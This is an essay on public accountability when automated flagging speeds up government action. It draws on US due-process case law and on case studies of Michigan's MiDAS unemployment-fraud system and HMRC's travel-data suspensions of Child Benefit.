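# Accountability when automated detection shortens the time before government acts

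## What the time between detection and action does for accountability

Governments look for patterns that suggest something is wrong, such as a tax return that does not match an employer's records, a benefit claim from somebody who has moved abroad, or a river rising faster than usual. Computers now do much of this work. An agency compares two databases, runs a statistical model over its case files, or connects cameras and river gauges to software. The system then marks some people, accounts, places or events as matching the pattern. Each mark is a *flag*, which agencies also call a hit, a match or an alert. A *false positive* is a flag on a person or thing that does not actually fit the pattern.

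After a flag, somebody stops a payment, freezes a bank account, sends police, or sends money to a district before a flood. The *interval* is the time between a flag and the first action that affects anyone. When clerks worked from paper files, it could last weeks. Much of that time was delay, while letters were in the post or folders sat on the wrong desk, but most of the checking also happened then. A clerk compared the file with other evidence, wrote to the person concerned, read the reply, and took the case to an official with authority to sign. Automated systems can cut the interval to days, minutes or seconds, which can remove the checking as well as the delay.

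### Why governments want a short interval

Governments mostly have good reasons for acting quickly. A thief who empties a bank account can move the money through several others before the victim has finished reporting the theft. A gunman may shoot while a supervisor is still reviewing the camera footage. Officials cannot delay a flood while they decide how to respond. In such cases a careful decision is worth very little if it comes too late, and a government that waited for certainty would have to answer for the delay too.

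Slow procedure can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) points out that the US Constitution guarantees a speedy trial partly because a defendant may sit in detention until the verdict. The guarantee holds even where more time would let the court hear more evidence. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) describes software at the US Social Security Administration that picks out disability claims likely to succeed in full, so that the agency can avoid holding full hearings on them. These claimants presumably get their money sooner. But the case for fast grants does not by itself support fast cut-offs, because a mistaken grant costs the treasury one award, while a mistaken cut-off takes income from someone who may have rent due.

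### Who has to answer, and to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor, who may be an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or an ombudsman. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough for researchers to check whether accountability exists in a given case, because people use the word for almost anything they like in a government, from openness to politeness.

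Publishing data does not satisfy the last condition, because nobody in particular has to read the data or respond. The consequences can be informal, though. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they can embarrass an agency in front of a parliament that can put pressure on the minister. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI laboratories: a record of who decided what provides answerability, which becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction, repair or sanction.

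The time between detection and action matters for accountability in two ways, even though accountability for Bovens comes after the fact, and courts and auditors can review a decision whether it took six weeks or six seconds. First, as Bovens also notes, officials who expect questions adjust their conduct in advance, and they need time to do so. Second, a forum such as a court or an auditor needs some conduct to ask about. An official who read a file and signed an order has something to explain. If software matched two records and a payment stopped overnight, there may be no such official, only an analyst who wrote the matching rule, a manager who set the threshold, a contractor who loaded the data, and a clerk who found out the next morning.

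Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a single body, hold the person at the top responsible first, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each individual on their own contribution. Courts often hold the organisation liable because they then do not have to work out which official did what. This can get money to the injured person, but it is less clear whether it changes how analysts act afterwards.

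An *accountability gap* exists when an action harms someone and no forum can make any person or body answer for it in time, or at all. The definition includes "in time" because some harms can't be undone by a later correction. If a family loses its home after a wrongful benefit cut, a judgment two years later restores the benefit but doesn't reverse the eviction.

### From flag to correction

It helps to split the process into steps, since a government can skip or reorder them one at a time.

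| Step | What happens | What a forum can examine later |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A system marks a person, account, place or event | The data, the matching rule, the error rate |
| Verification | Someone checks the flag against other evidence | What the checker looked at, and for how long |
| Decision | An official with legal authority chooses whether to act | The official's name, powers and reasons |
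| Notice | The agency tells the person what it means to do and why | Whether the person could understand the case and reply |
| Effect | The payment stops, the account freezes, the police arrive | When the harm began and how bad it was |
| Challenge | The person disputes the action before the agency, a tribunal or a court | How long this took, and who went without meanwhile |
| Correction | The agency reverses the action, pays what it owes and fixes the fault | Whether the same fault has hit other people |

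The law imposes duties at most of these steps. An agency needs lawful authority for the action, some basis in evidence, and usually a *responsible officer*, a named official who has authority over the action and answers for it. It must generally give the person reasons and some kind of hearing. *Prior notice* means the agency tells the person before the action takes effect and leaves time to reply. A *remedy* is anything a wrongly affected person can obtain afterwards, such as reversal, back payment, compensation or a court order.

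An agency doesn't have to follow the order of steps in the table. It can act on a flag immediately and check it later, or check it only if somebody complains. The agency may still complete every step, but the affected person now waits for the check without the money or the account, whereas before, the state kept paying while it checked.

### When the hearing has to come first

American constitutional law has an unusually explicit method for deciding what government must do before its action takes effect. The Constitution forbids government to take life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court has consistently held that this requires some form of hearing before anyone finally loses property. The dispute is over when that hearing must take place. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing, with oral evidence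 and a chance to confront adverse witnesses, before it stops their payments. Recipients have so little that someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on during the appeal.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the same applied to disability insurance. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces the facts from the opinion. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent Eldridge a questionnaire. After obtaining reports from Eldridge's physician and a psychiatric consultant, it wrote that it had tentatively found that the disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and offered time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that the problem was arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence to decide. Payments stopped after July. Eldridge sued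 for a hearing before the cut-off, won in two lower courts, and lost six to two in the Supreme Court.

The majority weighed three factors, and courts have used them since:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would take.

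On the first, the Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on need, so a recipient is more likely than a welfare claimant to have other resources. It admitted that this can be overstated, since people must be unable to work to qualify. On the second, most of the evidence came from doctors who had examined the patient, and medical reports can be presented quite well in writing. On the third, the Court made a serious argument for speed. If recipients could keep their payments coming by asking for a hearing, most would ask, and because welfare budgets are limited, the money paid to ineligible people in the meantime might come at the expense of deserving ones.

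The procedure upheld in *Mathews* still gave Eldridge notice, reasons, a right to see his file and a chance to reply in writing before his payments stopped, and lacked only an oral hearing. An agency that cuts someone off the morning after a data match gives much less, so *Mathews* should not be read as permission to act first and explain later. The second factor, the risk of error, may also weigh differently. The Court said that due process rules follow that risk in the general run of cases, but it was thinking of medical reports, and a raw flag can be wrong in most cases.

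The weakest part of the opinion is probably its treatment of what happened after the cut-off. The government conceded that a hearing decision would come more than a year later. The parties' figures for the agency's error rate ranged from 3.3% of all cases to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions. According to the Social Security Administration text, the Court gave little weight to either figure because claimants could add new evidence at every stage. That reason is fair, but the low figure presumably counts every decision that was never appealed as correct.

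Four years before *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered when government may seize property before a hearing, in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972). Margarita Fuentes had bought a stove and a stereo on instalments, owed about $200, and fell out with the seller over repairs to the stove. The seller filled in a form, a court clerk stamped it, and a deputy sheriff took both appliances the same day. The Court struck the procedure down. It held that a hearing must come while it can still prevent the loss, because neither a later hearing nor damages can undo an arbitrary taking. Government may seize first only in unusual situations. In those the Court had accepted, the seizure directly served an important public interest, there was a special need for very prompt action, and a government official applying a narrowly drawn statute had determined that the particular seizure was necessary. The Court's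 examples were tax collection, war, bank failure, misbranded drugs and contaminated food. LSU Law's *Emergency Decisionmaking* summarizes the emergency principle as "action first, review later".

Automated systems most obviously strain the requirement of a responsible official. In *Fuentes*, a state employee signed the paper, but the Court was troubled that nobody in government had looked at the basis of the claim or asked whether it was urgent.

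A claim of urgency also needs proof. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a house in Hawaii that the federal government had seized without warning the owner, four and a half years after police found drugs in it. An earlier case had allowed the surprise seizure of a yacht because an owner with advance warning could sail it away. A house can't be moved, so the Court held that to seize one without notice, the government must show that milder measures would fail, such as a recorded notice that blocks a sale, a restraining order or a bond. The Court also noted that the government profits from forfeitures, citing the Attorney General's 1990 call for prosecutors to increase them to meet a $470 million budget target. An agency that keeps what it recovers from suspected fraud has the same financial reason to treat cases as urgent.

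### How often a good system is wrong

The second *Mathews* factor is the risk of error, which one can calculate for flags. Take a benefit with 1,000,000 recipients, of whom 1%, or 10,000, are truly ineligible. Suppose a system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 2% of the other 990,000. It produces 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 false ones. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%.

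The vendor of this system could truthfully call it 98% accurate, since it classifies 979,200 of the million people correctly. But its precision is low because eligible recipients outnumber ineligible ones by 99 to 1. If 5% of recipients were ineligible, the same software would have a precision of about 70%. If only 0.1% were, precision would fall to about 4%. So a tool that works well on a group already under suspicion can do badly when an agency runs the same code on the whole population.

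Reviewers could check the flags first. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour days and checking 1,000 flags a day between them could spend 9.6 minutes on each flag, with no allowance for breaks. The 28,800 flags would then take about 29 working days, or nearly six weeks, and the average case would wait a little under three weeks.

Two agencies might use the same system and the same reviewers but stop payments at different points. One keeps paying until a reviewer has confirmed the flag, and during the wait it sends about 26,000 weekly payments to people who should not have them. The other stops all 28,800 payments on the first day and restores them as reviewers find mistakes. It avoids those improper payments but withholds about 57,000 weekly payments from people who qualify. Reviews take equally long at both agencies, but at the second the burden of waiting falls on eligible people instead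 of the agency.

Acting first could still be right. With these numbers, it does more good than harm if the loss prevented by each correct flag is more than 2.2 times the harm to each wrongly flagged person, because there are 2.2 wrong flags for every correct one (19,800 to 9,000). Blocking a bank transfer may easily pass that test, because the whole sum is lost without a block, and holding one disputed amount for a few hours may do little damage. Stopping a subsistence benefit probably fails it, because the state risks a few weeks of payments, some of which it may recover, while the recipient risks being unable to pay the rent.

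The comparison also favors the second agency by assuming that reviewers work just as quickly once payments have stopped. At that point a slow appeal no longer costs the agency anything from week to week, and experience gives some reason to doubt the assumption. According to a footnote to *Goldberg* in the Open Casebook text, New York's rules called for a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12. Counsel conceded in court that the state did not meet those limits.

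### Four kinds of speed

Susser uses "displacement" to mean moving slow, expensive work from the decision to the appeal. The office that makes the decision looks efficient, but someone else has to do that work later. Susser also distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed.

*Duration* is how long it takes to reach a judgment. A short duration causes trouble when software judges conduct before enough has happened to make sense of it. Susser imagines a message that reads like a death threat until later posts reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. *Timing* is whether the judgment comes before or after the conduct. Instant analysis lets a bank stop a payment mid-transfer, where once it could only investigate afterwards. Such prevention stops some thefts, but it also enforces every badly drafted rule to the letter.

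*Frequency* is how often a system evaluates someone. For a yes-or-no rule, such as whether someone on an ankle monitor has left the house, more frequent checks give a more exact answer. But when a system assesses a person over time, continuous scoring removes the chance to make good a slip before the next review, which someone whose creditworthiness is reviewed monthly would have. *Lived time* is how the person being evaluated experiences the process. Susser offers this part as a prompt for further thought, but the main point that people need time to understand a decision before they can accept or fight it seems right.

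Choices about speed also shift the balance between competing values, often without anyone saying so. Susser draws on Virginia Eubanks's account of how Indiana automated welfare enrolment. The contract made call-centre response time a key measure of performance, but not the accuracy of decisions, so staff had a reason to close cases early. Speed also affects people unequally. Some lenders fit cars with devices that disable them as soon as the borrower misses a payment, mainly for borrowers with poor credit. Better-off borrowers who miss a payment get time to put it right.

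### What a reviewer can do in ten minutes

The usual safeguard is to have a person review each flag before the agency acts on it, and some laws now give people a right to that review. How much the reviewer can check depends on the time available. If an agency has 20 reviewers working eight-hour days and receives 1,000 flags a day, each flag gets 9.6 minutes. That is enough time to confirm that two records carry the same name and date of birth, but not to call an employer or to write to the recipient and wait for an answer. If a proper check takes an hour, the agency needs 125 reviewers. If it keeps 20 and the flags rise to 10,000 a day, each flag gets 58 seconds.

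Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains why this squeeze is so common. One more automated decision costs almost nothing, but a person still has to examine each disputed one. As volume grows, the person assigned to review cases loses the practical ability to do so. In the article's example from private insurance, doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, the twenty reviewers would get through 480,000 flags a day.

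Haste also increases *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Approval rates are a rough sign of it. At 31% precision, about 69% of flags are wrong, and reviewers should reject them. If they approve 950 out of 1,000, more than 630 of those approvals must be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI laboratories to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. They regard the number of decisions changed after a challenge as the best single measure of control. A benefits agency could publish similar figures.

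The agency would first need to know the precision of its flags. Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies have people decide a random set of cases by hand and compare the results with the software's. They doubt that ordinary review, whether of the rules in advance or by courts afterwards, can do this job. They add that defending oneself against the government is a burden even for someone who wins. In the example above, the twenty reviewers could check a random sample of 400 flags in two and a half days, at an hour per flag, and estimate the precision to within about five percentage points. The 19,800 would benefit only if the agency did this before the first payments stopped.

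## Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did not measure how often its fraud flags were correct until it had acted on tens of thousands of them. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that cost $47 million according to FOX 17 (2016). Until August 2015, MiDAS could flag a mismatch in wage records, make a fraud finding, impose a penalty and deduct money from someone's pay without any employee reading the file. The agency later reviewed the findings that no employee had touched and reversed 85% of them.

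### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

Judge Alice Batchelder described the process in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A case usually began either when a former employer objected to a claim and the agency accepted the objection without question, or when the software compared someone's benefits with the wages that employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility depends on earnings in a particular week, so MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13. Someone who drew benefits in January and then earned $1,300 at a new job in March appeared to have earned $100 in every week of January and hidden it. The method tended to flag people who had found work, as the program wants them to do.

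The software then sent a questionnaire about "possible ineligibility or disqualification" that did not explain what the agency suspected or what evidence it had. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and the software ignored the answer "No". Another asked why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, none of which was that they had qualified. "I needed the money" led to a fraud finding, as did either of two answers that somebody else had filed or reported for the claimant. Four answers led to a demand for repayment without a finding of fraud. Only "Other" took the case out of automatic processing.

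The form had to reach the agency within ten calendar days of its mailing date. If it did not, the software recorded fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programs, later found that most of the automated fraud findings came from a failure to reply.

People failed to reply for understandable reasons. The software searched six years back, so its notices often went to people who had stopped claiming benefits long before. It sent letters to the postal address on file, or emails asking people to check an online account they no longer had reason to open. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow them up.

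The agency then sent its determination in three letters, in separate envelopes. They ended the person's eligibility, demanded the benefits back and added a penalty of four times that amount. One person owed $35,475, of which $7,095 was benefits and $28,380 was penalty. Interest ran at 1% a month, compounded daily, which adds about 62% to a debt in four years. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, said that no other state had a penalty that high and that most charged 10% to 15% of the benefits. The person had 30 days to protest. The letters gave a telephone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls to that number unanswered. If the person didn't pay, the software began taking their tax refunds and wages.

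Patti Jo Cahoo discovered a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Michelle Davison learned of the fraud finding against her about 18 months after it was made, when the agency intercepted her federal tax refund.

In these cases the agency had a long time to check the flags before it took any money, but it had eliminated the checking through automation. Batchelder observed that nothing about the scheme suggested a need for quick action, so the usual argument for acting first and reviewing later did not apply.

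### Policy made in code

Five years before MiDAS went live, the law professor Danielle Citron described this kind of problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it before it binds the public. But programmers who turn a statute into code have to settle questions that the statute leaves open, and their answers apply to everyone the system processes. Citron argued that agencies were in effect making policy this way without following the procedures for doing so. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Someone who appealed could get one decision corrected while the rule behind it stayed in place.

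Two MiDAS rules fit Citron's argument. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan traced the averaging of wages to a recommendation by CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project. The state also relied on CSG to write the software's specification, which called for automatic determinations when someone had not answered a questionnaire. Managers had asked for both rules in writing, whereas the errors in Colorado were made by programmers. If anything, this strengthens Citron's complaint, because the agency had a text it could have published for comment.

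The rule that treated silence as proof of intent to deceive seems to have been more than an internal instruction on how to weigh evidence, especially since it decided most of the automated cases. The agency could still defend it as one, because such instructions usually need no public comment. Michigan's statute also directed the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. Citron advised agencies to automate fixed rules and have people make the judgments that depend on circumstances. Even the two judges who ruled for the officials in *Cahoo* wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings about a claimant's intent.

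Public comment might have brought out the federal government's objection two years earlier. In September 2015 a Labor Department administrator told the state agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. Moffett-Massey, who had turned the feature off the month before, replied that staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. Moffett-Massey later testified that staff had no reason to think the practice was prohibited because it was unprecedented. In November 2015 the Labor Department reported that the state agency's practices broke federal law in six ways.

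### How many findings were wrong

In late 2016, the agency finished a first review, which covered 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, and reversed 93% of them. The agency's director later gave that figure as the error rate for MiDAS as a whole in a letter to the state auditor (Dale, 2023). The agency did the review itself, although Batchelder's dissent attributes it to the auditor.

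The final results, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are a better guide because they don't rely on a sample. They cover every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Upheld |
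|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

Together, that makes about 44,000 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70%. If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, and those results did not change, the agency reversed about 75% of the automated findings it reviewed later.

Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. This is the agency's best defence of the software. If it is right, the software was fairly good at finding overpayments but bad at telling mistakes from fraud.

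An interim breakdown of the cases with staff involvement makes the defence harder to accept. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of 6,872 reversals were of findings based on averaged wages, a method that the Labor Department had by then disallowed. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Many of these people may never have been overpaid, though nobody can now tell. Even an actual overpayment would not by itself have justified the fourfold penalty, which was for fraud.

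The two groups probably differed from the start, since people who never replied went straight to a default finding, so the gap between 85% and 44% is not a reliable measure of the value of having a person involved. The 44% is also very high for cases that investigators had seen. Wage averaging explains most of the reversals in the interim figures, and a reviewer who checks a flag against the same averaged wages that produced it has little chance of catching the error.

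The agency said it was refunding $20.8 million. Its fund of penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The state thus had the same kind of financial interest in fraud findings that the Supreme Court had noted in forfeitures.

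### Suing the state

In October 2014 the agency sent a questionnaire to Grant Bauserman and his former employer, Eaton Aeroquip. Both replied that he had not worked there while drawing benefits. In December the agency found fraud anyway and demanded $19,910. Bauserman appealed online the next day and later sent letters from Eaton explaining that a payment in 2014 was for work done in 2013. The agency took his tax refunds on June 16, 2015. He sued on September 9, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void. It then returned the money.

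The lawsuit continued as a proposed class action, and the first dispute was over the filing deadline. Michigan gives people six months to file a claim of this kind against the state, or notice of one, and each of the three courts that heard the case counted from a different date. The trial court counted from the day the agency withdrew its finding. The Court of Appeals counted from the agency's original notice, reasoning that the wrong was the lack of a fair process and the seizure was only the resulting damage. By that count, Bauserman's deadline was June 3, 2015, 13 days before the agency took anything.

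In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously held that the time limit for suing started when the state seized a person's property. It reasoned that the state constitution forbids taking property without due process, so nobody has a claim for money until the state has taken some. Bauserman's claim was therefore on time, as was that of a second plaintiff, Teddy Broe, who had missed the agency's messages because they went to an unused online account. Karl Williams's claim was too late because the agency had begun to garnish his wages by May 2014 and he joined the case 17 months later. The agency was still collecting from him at the time of the ruling.

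The next dispute was whether claimants could recover damages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2021) argued that no policy or custom had caused the alleged violation, that claimants had other remedies, and that only the legislature should decide whether the state pays damages for violating its constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected these arguments by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can recover damages for violations of their state constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch, or another branch has provided a remedy at least as protective. Ordinary benefit appeals were not such a remedy, because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS to take property without a hearing, rather than seeking another review of a benefits decision.

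Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that creating a right to sue for money is the legislature's job. He added that the majority's test gives lawmakers no guidance, since a remedy will count as adequate only if the court would have designed it the same way. The second point has some force, but the agency's position would have left people with a right to appeal findings that many of them had never received.

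The majority also held that the state is responsible for its agents' actions, whether or not they were following a policy. Bauserman therefore did not have to show which official had approved the questionnaire or the averaging rule. Holding the state itself responsible is the first of Bovens's answers to the problem of many hands, and it worked in this case. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million.

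The $20 million settlement covered only some of the about 40,000 people who had faced fraud findings. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) quotes the court order, which limited the class to people who were "forced to pay, or had their tax refunds intercepted", without a chance to be heard. Bridge Michigan put their number at more than 3,000, an average of less than $6,700 each before any legal fees. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Payments were scheduled for the first quarter of that year, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

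The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes an agreement in another lawsuit, over the agency's procedures. The agency agreed to keep using trained investigators, to send findings by post as well as email, and not to collect money while an appeal was pending. Most of these terms formalized changes it had already made. The agency may not have kept the last promise. Claim Depot describes a separate $55 million settlement for people from whom the agency collected money while a protest or appeal was pending, though a settlement does not prove the claim.

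### Suing the officials and the contractors

In March 2017, Cahoo, Davison and others sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors in federal court, mainly under a statute that allows damages against people who violate constitutional rights while acting for a state. The statute does not allow damages against the state or make supervisors liable merely because their staff did wrong, so the plaintiffs had to connect each defendant to a particular defect.

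The district court's account of each official's role shows how hard it was to assign responsibility. Debra Singleton ran the unit that collected overpayments, but had no role in deciding who had committed fraud and no power to stop a collection. When callers questioned a finding, Singleton's staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Doris Mitchell's unit assembled files so that the state could oppose claimants' bankruptcies, but did not check whether the findings were right. The court dismissed Singleton and Mitchell from the case. It kept as defendants Moffett-Massey, whose name appeared on the forms under "authorized by", and Geskey, whose policy group reviewed the forms. Geskey testified to having advised against the automatic fraud rules.

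Both officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The Sixth Circuit refused it in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) because the complaint alleged that the agency cut off benefits and seized money with no hearing first. By 2023 the district court had declined to certify a class, partly because each person's claim depended on whether notice had reached them. The evidence also showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped drawing benefits when the software flagged them. The agency took their money months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit held, two to one, that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and it granted immunity without deciding whether the forms were constitutional.

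Dating the loss from the seizure had made Bauserman's claim timely under the state deadline, but it hurt the plaintiffs in *Cahoo* because the agency had offered a hearing in the months before the seizure. Batchelder would have dated the loss from the determination, which ended eligibility and established the debt. On that view, the only process before the loss was the questionnaire, and a jury should have decided whether it was adequate and whether the two officials were responsible for it.

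The majority's reasoning is conventional, but it relies heavily on appeal rights that few people used. The agency's own figures show 4,955 cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 with no appeal, so about 7% of these cases were appealed. The majority accepted that the agency may have handled returned mail badly, but nobody had produced evidence tying that failure to these two defendants. It therefore counted the right to appeal in the defendants' favour without holding them responsible for any failure to tell people about it. The main consequence for Moffett-Massey, the director, was reassignment by the state to "special projects" in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017).

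The contractors had less success with their defences, at least before trial. FAST Enterprises, which built and configured MiDAS, argued that the agency was to blame and that FAST had followed its instructions in good faith. CSG argued that it had only advised. The district court said that a contractor can be liable for harm it could foresee, even if a state agency takes the final step. FAST had agreed to supply templates that met federal and state requirements. Good faith protects a firm that relied on the law as it then stood, but the law already required notice and required people to examine claims. The court found FAST's argument more compelling than CSG's, since FAST may have had little control over policy. CSG had urged the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that it concerned fraud, but the agency ignored the advice.

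The claims against both firms were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2023. Qualified immunity protected the two officials, but the companies that had helped design and build the system could not claim it because they were private contractors.

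## Britain's suspension of Child Benefit on the basis of travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, piloted a new way of finding people who should not be receiving a benefit before relying on it, a precaution Michigan's agency had not taken. HMRC ran the pilot for most of a year and counted how often the flags were right. The pilot went well, but between August and October 2025 HMRC stopped Child Benefit for 23,794 families using a process that differed from the one it had tested. About 14,400 of those families turned out to be entitled to the money.

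Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child. Claimants must generally live in the UK. HMRC checks this when somebody first claims, but may then have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep collecting the money for years. The fullest account of how HMRC tried to find these parents is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

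### What the travel records leave out

HMRC gave the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compared these details with its travel records and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

Those records came mainly from the passenger details that airlines must send to the Home Office before a flight. They list people who intended to travel, so they may include someone who cancelled late or missed the plane. Better records were not available, because Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office did not hold its data on arrivals in the systems it uses for sharing. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes two women whose Child Benefit HMRC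 stopped. One never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and the other was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal.

The Home Office could also miss a family's return because it used only flight data. A family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear to have stayed abroad. So could a Northern Irish family that flew out from Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across a land border where British and Irish citizens move freely. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). That is 90%, compared with about 61% for the whole rollout. But Northern Ireland accounts for only about 5% of the eligible families who lost payments,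 so most of these mistaken suspensions had other causes.

HMRC should have expected this, because the Home Office had advised it that the data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries. HMRC accepted the advice and designed its pilot around it.

### From the pilot to the rollout

For the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It dropped 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death or a government posting abroad. Experienced compliance staff then looked for the others in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax from wages. If someone had a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC left the claim alone. This removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches. The check could not help the self-employed, whom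 PAYE does not cover.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. The rollout differed in several ways, although it appeared similar.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Staff | Experienced compliance staff | Temporary staff |
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | Moved to the end of the enquiry |
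| Travel data searched | 12 months | Five years |
| First letter | Six pages | 14 pages for travellers to most of Europe, six for others |
| Enquiries that found the claimant ineligible | 61% | 39% |

HMRC moved the payroll check because of staffing. It had planned to use people with compliance experience who worked on tax credits, a benefit that was closing, but they were not free in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, since a payment may be a pension, the employer may operate abroad, and a company director can be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. HMRC decided this was too complicated for newcomers to do at the start. Marks first told MPs that the reason for the change was streamlining, in a letter summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The auditors' explanation is more useful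 because it means that HMRC lacked the people to run the process it had tested and went ahead at more than six times the scale.

The difficulty was also smaller than HMRC had thought. Once the problems were obvious, HMRC trained the new staff to run a simplified payroll check, which by mid-November had restored payments to 5,327 people, 22% of those suspended. If HMRC had run this check in August, those people would have kept their payments, and about half of the remaining enquiries would have been into ineligible claimants. The simplified check was less thorough than the original and favoured claimants, so it probably cleared some ineligible people.

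Nobody decided to extend the search of travel records to five years. The Home Office was matching claimants at about the same rate as before, so HMRC discovered the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period included old trips, some of which parents had taken before the child was born. According to The Detail, some letters asked about holidays three years earlier. HMRC wanted evidence that included tickets for the return journey, which few people keep that long.

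HMRC had a better reason for the longer letter. Some people who move to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) keep their right to Child Benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. But it sent the 14-page form, with more than 70 questions, to everyone who had travelled there, whatever their nationality. HMRC did not test the form or show it to its own customer service specialists. It could not tell the auditors how many people received it, though it believes most did.

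### Stopping the money before asking

In both the pilot and the rollout, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. The letter asking for evidence told claimants about the suspension, and they had a month to reply. The pilot had therefore temporarily cut off 1,411 eligible claimants before the rollout began. HMRC took the pilot as support for suspending payments before claimants replied, since most of the people it had suspended were ineligible.

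HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. The distinction matters in British law, which treats wholly automated decisions separately. It made less difference to the quality of the decisions because, with the payroll check gone, staff generally based them on a travel match and a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died.

HMRC had reasons for acting first. The legislation gives it discretion to suspend payments when eligibility is in question, and its smaller exercises had worked the same way. According to an internal report obtained by The Detail, a suspension also prompts people to get in touch. That is probably true, since people are more likely to notice missing money than a letter.

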